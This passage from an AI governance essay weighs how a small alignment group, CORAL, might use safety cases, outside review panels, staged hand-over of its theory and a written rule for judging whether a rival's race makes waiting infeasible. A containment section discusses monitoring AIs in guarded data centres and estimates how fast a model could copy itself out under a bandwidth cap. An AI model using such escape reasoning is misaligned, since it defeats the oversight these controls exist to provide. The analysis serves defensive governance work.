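CORAL would write a safety case before each dangerous step, such as the first large training run or the first time the system can act outside a test. A panel that CORAL had named in advance would review the case, and CORAL would continue only if a majority approved. This is the most direct answer to Wyeth's word "unilaterally", and a practical form of the principle of conformity. It only partly answers the objection from consent, because a few more experts still can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

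The panel needs physical or legal control. For example, the company that rents chips to CORAL could agree not to start any large run without the panel's signature. Otherwise the panel might end up like OpenAI's board in 2023, which dismissed Altman but could not keep him out.

AI companies have adopted some of this in a weaker form. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, and METR reviewed it. This is close to a safety case, but the report came five months after Anthropic released the model. Outside reviewers such as METR can find and report problems but can't stop a training run, even with the employee-level access that Amodei proposed in September. In November he asked Congress to give authorities the power to block dangerous models, which would come closer to letting outsiders stop a run.

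MIRI's draft goes further. Inspectors could refuse permission for a run before it began, and the coalition's technical staff could pause it if the model behaved worryingly. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written just after months of work on a public assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, argues that full openness would make the rules far simpler to work out and enforce. Without it, evaluators have to negotiate for each piece of evidence.

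A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years.

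CORAL would face the same temptation after years of believing in COSI, so it should ask its reviewers to argue that the system is dangerous, and pay them regardless of what they conclude. The reviewers would need many months to learn the theory, and during that time CORAL might lose its chance to finish first. Reviewers would also be hard to find, and if CORAL could recruit only its friends, the review would offer much less protection than it seemed to.

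### Handing the theory to someone larger

A group that can't afford to build could give its theory to an organisation that can. In the model with invented numbers, CORAL gained 0.19 percentage points from a 1 percent chance of finishing first. Suppose instead that it gives the theory to a company with a one-in-three chance of winning the race, and that this raises the company's chance of a good outcome from 10 to 15 percent. With a 30 percent chance of a worldwide halt, the gain is

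0.7 × 1/3 × 0.05 = 1.2 percentage points

That is about six times as much, even though the theory makes the company's system only slightly safer. The figure would be lower if the company responded by going faster, as the laboratories do in Gan's model.

This course also answers the objection that CORAL would add another competitor to the race. But CORAL would lose control over how others used the theory. A company might take the learning algorithm and leave out the slow parts that identify the user. It might use COSI's terms to reassure the public. Or it might find the theory useless, because COSI is a design for a new kind of system and the company has spent billions on language models.

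DeepMind's founders tried to set terms when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Google reportedly promised that the military would not use their technology, and it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never disclosed. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. The founders had rare talent to bargain with, whereas CORAL would have a theory, which Google could read without making a deal if it were already public.

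CORAL could therefore hand the work over in stages. It could first offer the interpretability tools, which are useful for checking a system and relatively hard to misuse, and hold back the learning algorithm until the recipient accepted outside reviewers.

A public project might be a better place for this work, since it wouldn't need to sell anything, but none now exists with the resources of a large company. CORAL could still ask its British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to find reviewers and negotiate with larger organisations. MIRI's draft would also give each country a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries that came under the research restrictions, such as an efficient algorithm. At present, a theorist who found one would have to choose among companies, governments and friends to report it to.

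### Building only a limited system

A group could also build something too weak to threaten everyone. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* mentions learning agents designed to be pessimistic about actions they haven't tried, so they stay close to what their designers know to be safe. Such an agent would miss good but unusual solutions. Wyeth thinks these systems are a real possibility, but that more should be achievable.

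For CORAL, the most useful limited system might be a program that inspects other people's models. If CORAL's definitions can identify an agent's goals, they might help evaluators find out what goals a company's AI has. An error would mislead the evaluators, which could be serious, but it would not directly put a superintelligence in charge. Outsiders could test the program on small models with known goals before anyone relied on it.

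A stronger option is to contain the system. In Plan A, developers keep human-genius AIs in guarded data centres, monitor them with AIs from other companies and countries, and hire people to look for ways they could escape. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that an AI would need decades to copy itself out over the network. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the transparency plan, which allows about one megabyte of data to leave per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could escape in 12 days, and only a model about a thousand times larger would need decades. Escape would still be difficult, because other traffic would compete for the same connection and the public could inspect everything that left. But the bandwidth limit alone gives less protection than the essay suggests. The planners don't think any of these measures would contain a true superintelligence.

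Guarded data centres are far beyond CORAL's means. A limited system is a good way to earn trust and collect evidence while there is time, but it does little about the danger that makes Kosoy consider building at all. If a rival really is months away from building an unaligned superintelligence, a cautious assistant will not prevent it. Limits can also erode, as they did when companies turned chatbots into agents.

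### Why a racing group is a bad judge of the race

Whichever of these courses CORAL takes, it might at some point have to decide whether waiting for stronger validation has become infeasible, which is the question in Kosoy's fourth condition, and it would then be badly placed to judge.

CORAL would know little about its rivals, who have reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to hide it. It would also have an interest in concluding that they are about to finish, since that would let it do what it has worked towards for years. American estimates of Soviet missiles show how much such interests can matter. In June 1961 the main intelligence estimate put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental launchers at 50 to 100. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought there were at least 120, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there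 were only a few. By September, satellite photographs had brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25, and the true figure was lower still.

Repeated checking makes the problem worse. Suppose CORAL reviews the race every month, and each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to finish. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that one group gets many chances to make the mistake. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers the figure to 8 percent. The real improvement would be smaller, because a forecaster who is wrong one month is usually still wrong the next.

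Good forecasters also change their minds. In July 2026 Plan A assumed that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is not quite the same as the arrival of superintelligence, but a group that had planned around 2030 would have felt much less able to wait.

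### A written rule for the fourth condition

CORAL could deal with some of this by writing a rule while no decision is urgent. The numbers in the following example are choices, and another group might reasonably pick different ones.

1. **Judges.** CORAL names five people: two forecasters, two engineers who have trained large models, and a specialist in arms control. None has a stake in an AI company or is a friend, funder or co-author of CORAL's members. CORAL has no vote. If a judge leaves, the others choose the replacement.
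2. **Question.** Is it more likely than not that a particular project will complete an unaligned superintelligence within 12 months, and that nobody will stop it in time?
3. **Evidence.** The judges may rely on tests by evaluators with inside access, measurements of how much AI research the project's systems do without human help, and computing capacity that outsiders have confirmed. They also need a written refusal from the project to pause on terms that would bind CORAL too. Company announcements, leaks and CORAL's own forecasts are not enough by themselves.
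4. **Decision.** Waiting counts as infeasible only if at least four judges answer yes at two meetings 60 days apart. The finding expires after 90 days.
5. **Split.** If three or fewer answer yes, CORAL does not build. Each judge writes down what evidence would change their mind, and they meet again after 60 days. In the meantime CORAL offers its tools and unpublished results to the most careful project that will accept outside review.
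6. **Changes.** CORAL can amend the rule, but an amendment takes effect only after a year.

A yes would satisfy only Kosoy's fourth condition. The panel reviewing the safety case could still stop the group from building the AI if the theory or the tests were inadequate.

Requiring four votes out of five is deliberately cautious. If each judge is wrong 16 percent of the time and their errors are independent, four or more will wrongly call waiting infeasible about 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a simple majority. But when waiting is infeasible, fewer than four will say so about 18 percent of the time. CORAL can accept that risk while its chance of finishing first is tiny, because it loses little by staying out. A group with an even chance of winning would have a better argument for a simple majority.

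In December 2026 the judges should have answered no, because there was no confirmed evidence that any project was within a year of superintelligence. They would also have had no written refusals to consider, because nobody had offered the companies a pause that would also bind CORAL.

Under the 12-month limit, CORAL would have at most ten months left to build after two meetings. If it needed three years, the judges would have to forecast that far ahead, and their answer would be much less reliable. CORAL can reduce this problem by finishing as much of the theory and small-scale testing as possible before it asks them. If Byrnes is right that a new algorithm could lead to superintelligence with almost no warning, the judges might never see enough evidence to say yes, and CORAL would then miss its chance to build even if its theory was sound.

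CORAL could also break the rule when it became inconvenient, as other developers have rewritten their promises. To make that harder, it could write the rule into its contract with the company that rents it chips, so that the company would allow a large run only after both the judges and the safety panel had signed off on it.
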